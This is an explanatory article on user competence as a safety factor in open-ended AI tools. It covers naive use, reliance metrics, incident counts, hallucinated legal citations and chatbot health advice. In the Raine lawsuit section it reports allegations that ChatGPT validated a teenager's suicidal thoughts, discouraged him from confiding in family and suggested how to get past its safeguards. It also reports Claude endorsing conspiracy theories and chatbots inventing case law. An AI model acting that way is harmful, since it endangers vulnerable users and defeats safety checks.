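# User competence as a safety factor in open-ended AI tools

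## What user competence means for open-ended AI tools

Open-ended AI tools accept any request and have no fixed list of functions. They include chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants built on similar models, and AI agents, which take actions such as running commands or sending messages. User competence is the ability to make good requests of such a tool, judge its answers, supervise its actions and know when not to use it. Anyone can use these tools without a licence, a course or a manual, so the outcome of a request depends partly on who makes it. Research on the subject draws on human factors engineering, which applies knowledge of people's abilities and limits to the design of machines, and on newer experiments with chatbot users.

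Harm can follow from a harmless intention. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the ill effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that the literature dealt only with reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, and he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After reading in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He then went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a reference range that ends at 7.3. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

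The doctors never had the conversation log, so they don't know what ChatGPT told him. They think the answer probably concerned some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. It is therefore hard to say how much of the harm to attribute to the model and how much to the man, who may never have mentioned that he meant to eat the bromide.

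On the facts available, this was naive use, meaning use without intent to harm by someone who does not know a limit of the tool, or of their own knowledge, that matters for the task. Malicious use is intended to harm or deceive someone. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) draw a similar line in *Ask ChatGPT*, which limits its review of chatbot risks to everyday users with no malicious intent and no interest in hacking the system. Not all use without malicious intent is naive, however. A person who knows that chatbots invent references but skips the check because it is late is careless rather than naive. The term describes a use rather than a kind of person, so a surgeon may be a naive user when asking about contract law.

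### Why a text box gives so little guidance

People can learn a lot about what a machine with fixed controls can and can't do by looking at it. A ticket machine lists its destinations, and a microwave has a timer and a few power levels. Designers can also block bad actions. For example, an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, can lock out any dose above a limit.

An AI tool's text box looks the same to someone who wants a limerick and someone who wants a drug dose, and the answer may come in the same even prose whether or not the model is reliable on the subject. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that the generality of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can foster an illusion of universal competence and so mask their weaknesses in particular fields. It also cites research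 in which people struggled to use a model's successes and failures in one field to predict how it would do in another.

Habit makes this worse. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), users expect a new device to work like the ones they know, and errors become more likely when it doesn't, as when a dial turns the opposite way from those on earlier devices. Using a chat window is most like talking with a person, and a person who talks fluently about drug doses usually knows something about them, so users may expect the same of a fluent AI tool.

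Chatbots give some guidance by refusing certain requests, adding disclaimers and sometimes asking what the user is trying to do. But the model generates most of these cues, so unlike a lockout on a medical pump, they can appear or disappear depending on how the user words the request.

### Four skills, and two kinds of knowledge

User competence splits into four skills, which come into play at different moments.

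Asking means giving the tool the facts and the purpose that the answer depends on. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical patient with newly diagnosed heart failure who asks a chatbot about diet. The chatbot gives generic advice to consume less sodium and, for general health, more fluid. The advice doesn't account for the patient's diuretic dose, kidney function or recent changes in weight, and the patient follows it strictly. The patient would already need some knowledge of heart failure to know which facts to supply.

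Checking means comparing the answer with something independent of it, such as a reference work, a test run or a professional's opinion. Supervising applies to agents and includes reading approval prompts (requests for the user's permission before the agent's next action), noticing when a job has gone wrong, and stopping it. Users have less chance to reconsider an agent's action than a written answer, which has no effect until someone acts on it. Some actions, such as sending an email to a stranger, can't be undone.

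Abstaining means recognising when the tool is the wrong choice for a task. Some evidence suggests that people already do this. *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT* reports that survey respondents asked most often about beauty products, vitamins and dietary supplements, and much less often about birth control or drugs for giving up smoking. It infers that users are more cautious where they see more risk. That is plausible, but it may be that more people want advice on vitamins than on quitting smoking. The inference also concerns only the risk that people perceive, and the man with bromism presumably saw changing his table salt as a low-risk matter of diet.

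These skills rest on two bodies of knowledge, and a person can have one without the other. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, with the skill to use and evaluate them. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of the task. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a study in which investigators asked ChatGPT whether a patient could safely take Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, with verapamil, a heart drug. ChatGPT confidently reported no interaction. Etkin and Joralemon write that any prescriber would see the danger, and a prescriber would presumably see it without knowing anything about language models. A machine-learning engineer might know exactly why such models make errors and still have no reason to suspect this error. Domain experts can also miss errors if they lack AI literacy. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the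 lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. The lawyers were qualified to read case law but seem not to have known that a chatbot can make it up.

FDA's guidance makes the same distinction. Its list of user characteristics that can affect safe operation has separate entries for experience with the particular device and for education and health literacy related to the medical condition.

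### Misuse, use error and foreseeable misuse

The terms for people's failures with automated systems predate chatbots, and they can confuse newcomers because "misuse" has at least three meanings. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished four terms. Use is when operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is when they rely on it too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is when they neglect or underuse it, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, and leave the operator with whatever jobs remain.

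Parasuraman and Riley's account of disuse depends on base rates. Suppose that a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and that an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of healthy cases. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, which produce 99 true alarms, but there are also 999 false alarms, so about nine alarms in ten are false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to a badly set alarm. Throughout their scheme, Parasuraman and Riley place some of the blame on designers and managers, whose abuse of automation, they hold, can promote both misuse and disuse by operators.

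Engineers of medical devices went further and replaced the term "user error" with "use error". The FDA guidance of 2016 defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user did not expect, where the device alone did not cause the result and where harm did or could follow. The definition does not mention carelessness. (FDA revised the guidance in August 2026; Research Collective, a human factors firm, reports that the definitions were updated but the framework is unchanged.) The international standard, IEC's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2020), names inadequate usability as a cause of use errors and counts them as part of normal use. It classes as abnormal use only deliberate acts that reasonable interface design could not prevent, such as sabotage or reckless disregard of safety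 information. The Johner Institut, a German consultancy on medical devices, explains that the aim is to reduce errors that come from poor usability, not to blame the user.

Calling a mistake "user error" makes the remedy a warning or a course, whereas calling it "use error" means the manufacturer has to look at the design first. FDA holds that changing the design usually works better than changing labels or training, because a label may not be at hand and training depends on memory. That judgement is about devices with a definite set of tasks. FDA asks manufacturers to list the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if performed wrongly or not at all, and to test them with users. Nobody could write such a list for an open-ended AI tool, because users can type any request into it.

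The third meaning of misuse is legal. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The intended purpose is the one the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The definition does not depend on the user's intent, so it covers much naive use and could cover some malicious use.

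Health questions show why such a category is needed. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the case, pointed to the company's terms, which say the service is not for diagnosing or treating any condition. Yet *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's own report that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. Use on that scale is foreseeable in the ordinary sense of the word, whether or not the Act's high-risk rules cover a general chatbot.

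### Measuring reliance

Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and its rate is the share of wrong advice that a user accepts. Underreliance is rejecting right advice, and its rate is the share of right advice that a user rejects. Both can hurt people. *But it sounded confident* notes that misplaced trust in medical chatbots can harm health, and so can misplaced scepticism. Discrimination is the rate at which a user accepts right advice minus the rate at which they accept wrong advice. The invented figures below are for four users who each receive 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong.

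| User | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 40 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Checks | 72 | 4 | 20% | 10% | 70 points |

A fall in overreliance alone is poor evidence that a course or a design has made users more competent. Users can avoid overreliance without any skill by rejecting everything the tool produces, and a warning that scared everyone off would have the same effect.

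Using the tool well also means finding other answers to replace rejected advice, as well as telling right advice from wrong. A user who accepts everything ends up with 80 right answers. A user who checks accepts 72 right answers and rejects 24 pieces of advice, so they must solve more than 8 of those 24 another way to come out ahead. The more accurate the tool, the harder it is for a fallible checker to improve on it, at least when all errors are equally serious.

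Reliance is harder to measure in practice. Ibrahim and colleagues, who stress that overreliance is a behaviour and not an attitude, point out that agreement with the AI doesn't show whether people followed it or already thought the same. Some experimenters therefore ask for an answer before and after the advice. They count how often people switch, or compute the "weight of advice", which is the shift in the answer divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. These measures suit a single question with a single answer, but a chatbot's reply may be right in four paragraphs and wrong in the fifth, its influence may build up over many turns, and a question about a marriage may have no agreed correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes in such cases, although outcomes also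 depend on luck.

### From a wrong answer to a harm

The measures fit into a simple piece of accounting:

expected harm per use = chance of an error × chance it is accepted × chance it is acted on × cost

Each probability is conditional on the step before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of answers contain a serious error, users accept 40% of those errors, they act on a quarter of the errors they accept, and acting on one costs $2,000 on average. The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.25 × $2,000, or $10 per use. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1%, but users who have come to trust it accept 80% of the remaining errors, the expected harm falls to $4. Expected harm therefore falls by a factor of only 2.5, even though the error rate falls by a factor of five.

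Each skill affects a different factor in the product. Making better requests lowers the chance of an error, checking lowers the chance that the user accepts it, and supervising an agent can stop the action or limit the harm it does. Abstaining removes the use from the sum, along with its benefits. When an agent acts without waiting for approval, acceptance and action are no longer separate steps, and two of the user's chances to prevent harm become one or none.

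"Acted on" has to include doing nothing. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, is suing OpenAI. Winters alleges that GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, recommended that he stay at home and limit his movement in response to his dizzy spells, and described tenderness in his groin as probably nothing dangerous. He entered hospital the next day with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. If his claims are true, he was harmed by following advice to stay at home. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

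The formula leaves out the harm from rejecting good advice, and its average can hide a rare catastrophe among many trivial errors. The middle terms are also hard to estimate. The FDA, which also defines risk as probability combined with severity, acknowledges in its guidance that the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine and advises manufacturers to go by severity instead. That advice is less useful for a tool whose worst outcome depends on what the user asks.

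### Why competence stays hidden

Most tests of AI models involve no human user. A script sends the model a fixed question, records the answer and scores it against a key. The test writer has already phrased the question, usually with every relevant fact included, and no user has to check the answer or act on it. Such a test estimates only the first term of the formula, and only for well-written questions. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what a score of 85% on MMLU, a well-known exam for language models, could mean to an everyday user.

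Informal tests have the same gap. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put the salt question to four chatbots and found that none repeated the bromide mistake, though he was troubled by what their health answers left out. This is good news about the models, but Illingworth already knew the danger. A reader who does not know what a complete answer contains is unlikely to notice what is missing. An Oxford experiment with medical scenarios found that tests with real users can produce very different results from tests of the model alone.

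Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of harm from overreliance on language models, and that the known cases are often isolated. They attribute this partly to a lack of valid ways to measure overreliance. They may be right, but missing measurements are not evidence that the problem is large. Until more tests include users, the main evidence from outside the laboratory will be incidents that someone noticed and reported.

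## How much recorded AI harm comes from naive use

Nobody can yet reliably estimate what share of recorded AI harm comes from naive use. It accounts for a small share of the AI incidents reported in the press, much less than malicious use. But news coverage is a poor sample, because journalists are more likely to report on a fraudster who cloned a company director's voice than on someone who lost a few hundred dollars by following a chatbot's tax advice. Court decisions, audits of scientific papers and chat logs show many more ordinary mistakes and many more people in difficulty, but most of these sources don't measure harm.

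### Three counts of incidents

Most counts of AI harm start from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news stories about AI harms and near misses. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that anyone can submit an article through a web form, editors review it, and all the articles about one event become a single incident. Contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred. Richards and colleagues downloaded 962 incidents and 4,743 articles in March 2025. Most contributors had submitted one article, and a handful, led by current or former editors, had submitted hundreds. Richards and colleagues warn that sampling bias heavily affects any statistics drawn from the database.

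*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) combined this database with a similar one, AIAAIC, and kept the 499 incidents where a generative AI system was at fault. Two researchers coded the incidents by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. They recorded every "failure mode" that contributed to an incident, so one incident can have several codes. Malicious use was the most common, with 198 incidents. Undisclosed or unwelcome use, where people expected human work and got AI output, contributed to 80 incidents, hallucination, where a system presents false claims as facts, to 56, and improper use to 23.

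Improper use is the code nearest to naive use, but it is narrower. Li and colleagues define it as using generative AI for a task that needs a professional licence or training, or that falls under industry standards, without properly reviewing the output. A Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce, and who said she hadn't realised that ChatGPT could invent them, is an example of both improper and naive use. A case in which someone follows a wrong answer about repairing a boiler at home might be coded only as hallucination. If every hallucination incident were naive use, and none overlapped with the 23 incidents of improper use, the total would be 79 incidents, or 16% of the 499. That overestimates naive use, because the two codes overlap in court cases and a hallucination can do harm without any mistake by a user. The lower figure, which counts only the 23 incidents of improper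 use, is just under 5%.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann (2025) sorted 200 incidents by six mechanisms of harm, again allowing more than one each. She drew the incidents at random from the AI Incident Database, and they covered every kind of AI. AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output, contributed to 89. Most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms. In 48 others somebody intended harm, but Hoffmann couldn't tell whether a user had misused an ordinary model or a developer had built a harmful one.

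The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker uses a language model to label every incident in the AI Incident Database, and it classes about half of them as intentional. A set of these labels on the database's own site has 416 intentional incidents, 560 unintentional and 12 other, which makes 42% intentional. The difference may come from the addition of newer incidents, many of which involve deepfake scams. The MIT team reports that its labels agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and it advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

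| Count | Incidents | Who labelled them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 499, generative AI only | Two researchers, several codes per incident | Malicious use 198, improper use 23 |
| Hoffmann | 200 at random, all AI | The author, several mechanisms per incident | AI failures 89, most incidents unintentional |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Whole database, all AI | A language model, one intent per incident | About half intentional |

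### Why the counts disagree

The sources differ most in the kinds of AI they cover. Hoffmann's examples of AI failure include wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, crashes of cars with driver assistance, and an algorithm that overstated the risk that black defendants would reoffend. None involves a person typing a request into a text box. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents of all kinds, by Velázquez and colleagues, found that most harms were not malicious and that most fell on the person dealing directly with the system. Li and colleagues compared those results with their own, in which most harms were malicious and most fell on other people, and they attribute the contrast to a real difference between generative AI and older systems.

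Deepfakes explain much of the malicious use in Li and colleagues' 499 incidents. Of these, 280 involved systems that produce images, video, audio or a mixture, and malicious use was the most common code for each of those types. Hallucination was prominent among the 219 incidents with text. Malicious use therefore probably makes up a smaller share of chatbot incidents than the 40% it makes up of the whole set. The number of faked videos is little help in judging how dangerous it is for unskilled people to ask a chatbot questions.

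The results also depend on which victims are counted. Most of the incidents in Li and colleagues' set harmed bystanders, such as a woman whose face someone had put into a pornographic image. Among incidents that harmed people who used or built the system, the most frequent code was hallucination. Counting only harm that users bring on themselves would therefore show much less malicious use. It would also leave out part of the harm from naive use, because a lawyer who relies on citations the AI invented can harm a client who never used the tool.

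Giving each incident a single label tends to hide naive use. When someone presents AI-invented cases in court, Li and colleagues record both hallucination and improper use, because they judge that both were necessary for the harm. The MIT scheme gives each incident one main cause, which the database's site lists as AI for 699 incidents and a human for 281. A labeller who has to choose between a model's false answer and a user's failure to check it may well choose the model. The scheme has a subdomain called "overreliance and unsafe use", but few incidents can be in it. The five largest of the scheme's seven domains hold 948 of the 988 incidents. If each incident has one domain, as the totals suggest, at most 40 (4%) remain for the domain that contains overreliance and the domain of social, economic and environmental harm combined. That share is close to the 5% that Li and colleagues code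 as improper use, but the two categories have little in common.

The three schemes also classify carelessness differently. Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm in the middle. She counts both as unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise, so her unintentional group can include a company that ignored an obvious danger. Li and colleagues would class a student who hands in an AI-written essay under undisclosed or unwelcome use. The MIT scheme would put the same student under malicious actors, because its definition of fraud mentions AI-facilitated plagiarism. Hoffmann excludes homework from her misuse category, which she limits to malicious acts. None of the three separates naive use from carelessness. "Unintentional" is therefore a much wider category than naive use, and Hoffmann's 89 AI failures can't be counted as 89 user errors.

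### How reporting bias could reverse the order

The press covers only some AI harms, and contributors submit only some of that coverage to incident databases. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, quotes Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, who calls all the world's reporting "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. Li and colleagues suspect that sensational and familiar events such as deepfake impersonations are overreported, and that people hide AI use their school or employer hasn't approved. People who act on a chatbot's bad advice may also be less likely to report it, since they have nobody to accuse except perhaps the chatbot's maker and may be embarrassed.

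A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a malicious case is ten times as likely to enter the databases as a case of improper use. To put the two on an equal footing, each of the 23 recorded cases of improper use has to stand for ten. That makes 230 against 198, so improper use would account for 230 of 428 cases, or 54%, compared with 10% in the recorded figures. For a reporting ratio r, the general formula is:

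improper use as a share of the two = 23r ÷ (23r + 198)

| Malicious cases more likely to be reported by a factor of | Improper use as a share of the two |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 8.6 | 50% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 20 | 70% |

The order flips at a ratio of about 8.6 (198 divided by 23). With only 23 improper use cases, a few different coding decisions would move that point. If Li and colleagues had coded 30 incidents as improper use, the order would flip at 6.6.

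The ratio of ten is illustrative. Nobody knows the real one, and it could even be below one for some kinds of case. Journalists have eagerly reported on lawyers who cite invented cases, whereas scam victims may never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, often because news stories about a scam don't identify the tool used. Reporting also changes over time. According to Booth, reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022, and Atherton attributes part of the general rise in incidents to closer media attention. The calculation therefore can't establish that naive use is the more common problem, but it does show that a ranking based on news stories is too fragile to settle the question.

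### Court filings with invented material

AI errors in court filings can be counted without relying on news stories, because opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases that a filing cites. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions about filings with AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in his notes to the database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, that he includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on such material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. He does not try to cover every false citation or every use of AI in court.

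Most of the cases involve people without lawyers. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that more than 800, or a little over a third, involve licensed lawyers. The split in the United States is similar. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries when it downloaded the database on 12 October 2026. Self-represented people accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives roughly the same proportions for the 1,058 American cases recorded by the start of June. The labels contain some errors. In a 2025 sample of 117 American cases labelled as involving lawyers and other legal staff, Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, found two that involved self-represented people and one duplicate.

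The 2,334 cases in a single field far outnumber the 23 cases of improper use across all fields. Part of the gap is due to timing. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine and a half months of 2026, so most of them are too recent for Li and colleagues to have included. The rest of the gap suggests that the incident databases miss many small failures.

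It is less clear how many of these filings were naive. A tenant defending an eviction alone may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, or where to look one up. But Charlotin points out, in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, that many of the self-represented people whom courts have sanctioned over AI are also vexatious litigants, meaning people who persistently bring groundless cases. Knowing more about chatbots might improve their citations without stopping them from bringing such cases.

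Lawyers have had less excuse since June 2023, when a federal judge in New York fined two of them $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. The case became famous, so lawyers who don't check AI-generated citations in 2026 are more likely to be careless than naive. The rise in cases since then doesn't prove that the publicity failed, because far more lawyers now use AI. *Mata* also shows that a case can be hard to classify. The lawyers may have been naive when they first trusted ChatGPT, but when the other side questioned the citations, they stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith.

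The number of recorded cases has recently fallen. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, though the later figures may rise as he finds more decisions. He also thinks the total is small, all things considered. He may be right, but the total can't be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. The database is also best at recording the error that is easiest to catch, which is citing a case that doesn't exist. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points for the client or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. The cited cases were real, so a search for nonexistent ones would miss these errors.

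*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers for works that don't exist, so its count doesn't depend on anyone objecting. Its conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932 invented references. They were especially common in small teams and among early-career researchers, which would fit inexperience but also heavier use of AI. Checks by preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction. A single false reference usually does little damage, and one paper can contain several, so this figure isn't comparable with a number of court cases, but it gives a better idea of how many errors go unnoticed.

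### What chat logs record

Companies that run chatbots can see problems that never reach a court or a newspaper. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The corresponding shares of messages were 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.03%, though the 0.05% also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The Decoder, a technology news site, calculated that with 800 million weekly users, the shares of users amount to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1.2 million in each of the other groups. The groups overlap, so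 the three numbers can't be added together.

OpenAI warns that small changes in method can change such low rates a great deal, and that a system sensitive enough to find most true cases will also flag people who are well. Suppose, for example, that 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detector finds 80% of them but also flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of all users, and more than 40% of those flags would be false.

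Even a perfect detector would measure distress, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will be suicidal in any week whatever software they use, and a conversation with the chatbot may help them. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to compare outcomes for similar people who did and didn't use it.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations for "disempowerment potential" (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). A conversation has this potential if it could leave users with false beliefs about reality, or lead them to let the AI make moral judgements for them or decisions that should reflect their own values. The most common severe form was distortion of reality, which occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was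 severely vulnerable. Problems were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships, lifestyle and health.

Sharma's team chose the word "potential" because a chat log seldom reveals what the user did next. They did find some actual harm. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said they regretted it. One complained that "it wasn't me". Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and acted on them. Yet users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A count based on complaints would miss most of these conversations, because the people at risk were satisfied at the time.

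### Distress is different from lack of skill

The people in these logs usually don't belong in the total for naive use. Naive use comes from missing knowledge, whereas a person in a manic episode may be able to explain that a chatbot can be wrong and still believe it when it confirms their belief that the neighbours are spies. A lesson on how language models work would do little to help that person. Sharma and colleagues make a related distinction when they treat vulnerability as something that may make disempowerment more likely without being a form of it.

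OpenAI's tests show how much the model matters in such cases. The company gave two versions of GPT-5 more than 1,000 mental health conversations, deliberately chosen to be difficult, and an automated grader judged how often the replies complied with OpenAI's own guidelines. The older version complied 27% of the time and the newer one 92%. In conversations about self-harm and suicide, compliance rose from 77% to 91%. Both versions received the same conversations, so none of the improvement came from more competent users. Clinicians who reviewed replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, and the tests didn't measure how many people came to less harm. Still, the results suggest that a company can reduce bad replies to people in crisis without training users.

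It is not always clear whether a case counts as naive use. Someone who asks a chatbot how to reply to every message from a partner, dozens of times, may be lonely, may not have considered what the habit does to the relationship, or both. The order of events can help to classify such cases. The man with bromism still counts as a naive user because his mistake led to his psychosis. A person who was already delusional when the conversation began mostly belongs in another category, though a more sceptical user might have been harder to draw in.

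### Asking people whether AI advice has cost them

Surveys reach people whose losses never appear in a log or court record, but the results depend heavily on the question and sometimes on who conducts the survey. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following financial advice from an AI chatbot. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform with a commercial interest in showing that chatbot advice is worse than professional advice.

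If the 19% held for all American adults, roughly 50 million people would have lost at least $5 billion in total. That is hard to reconcile with a few dozen recorded incidents of improper use, even allowing for severe underreporting. Some respondents probably did lose money on bad advice and told nobody. Others may have lost money on good advice, for example by buying shares that a chatbot described accurately but that later fell. The figure also leaves out any gains. A better survey would record what the advice was, whether it was wrong when given, and what the person would have done otherwise. The 19% is evidence that many people blame a chatbot for a loss, but without that information it is weak evidence of how many are right to do so.

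### The dispute over blame in the Raine lawsuit

Companies and users also disagree about what counts as a user's fault. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him information about methods.

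In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It argued that, if anything could be called a cause, the harm came at least partly from his misuse of the product, including unauthorised and unforeseeable use. Its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before first using it. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response disturbing and objected that OpenAI was blaming a teenager for breaking its terms by engaging with ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act. The family also says that ChatGPT gave him the idea for getting past its safeguards.

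In its argument, OpenAI uses "misuse" to mean use that its terms forbid. This is very different from malicious use, and it doesn't depend on the user's competence. The claim that the use was unforeseeable looks weak. OpenAI had a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm and had trained the model to respond to people at risk, so it almost certainly expected some users to need that response. A month before filing its answer, it also published an estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Its argument about causation is stronger, because a use can be foreseeable without having caused the death. A court would have to weigh the user's earlier suicidal thoughts and the model's repeated referrals to help against the other things the model wrote.

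A researcher coding the case would face the same dispute. Under Li and colleagues' scheme, it might count as a failure of safety guardrails or as a lack of robustness against adversarial prompting, their term for requests designed to make a system misbehave. The first code emphasizes the developer's role and the second partly the user's, and the choice depends on whose account the coder believes. Either way, the case would be a poor example of naive use, because Raine chiefly lacked safety and support, not skill with chatbots. More such disputes are coming. According to OpenAI, a court has joined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers have said they intend to file more.

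### Severity as well as number

Incident counts are a poor measure of harm, because one entry may cover a single victim or thousands. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, many of them of real women and minors. Hoffmann describes an unintentional harm, in which a voice recognition system flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as suspicious. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas. A database could record each of these cases as one incident, the same as a case that embarrassed one lawyer.

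The incident codes are little help in ranking severity because Li and colleagues coded the worst case when they couldn't tell whether harm had occurred. When a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, for example, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered badly. This approach is reasonable for a catalogue of possible harms, but it makes mild outcomes hard to tell from severe ones.

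Court penalties give a rough measure of the harm from one kind of careless or naive use. By Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers have a dollar figure, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. Some of these sums include the other side's legal fees, but they leave out the client's lost case and the court's time. Malicious use can do far more harm. Li and colleagues' set includes companies that lost money to deepfakes of their executives, as well as people depicted in pornography they never made, a harm that dollar figures don't measure.

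Adjusting for severity can undo the effect of the reporting correction. In the figures in which improper use overtakes malicious use, 230 cases to 198, malicious use would still account for 90% of the damage from the two if a malicious case did ten times as much damage on average. The two adjustments are also connected. If the press prefers serious cases, the unreported cases of improper use are probably milder than the 23 that made the news, and counting them at full weight would exaggerate their importance.

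Naive use may therefore be the more common of the two and still do less harm in total. An average isn't enough to tell, however, because a few naive uses, such as the bromide case, are very harmful, and an ordinary misunderstanding can do more damage when an agent can delete files or send money.

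## Why people with a capable model still make poor decisions

Incident records cover only harms that somebody noticed, and they rarely include the conversation that led to the harm. In an experiment, researchers can follow a request from the first message to the final decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK, most of whom could use a chatbot. People with a chatbot were no better than people without one at choosing the right kind of care, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong. But when the researchers gave the same models the whole scenario, the models could nearly always name a plausible condition.

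### How the Oxford experiment worked

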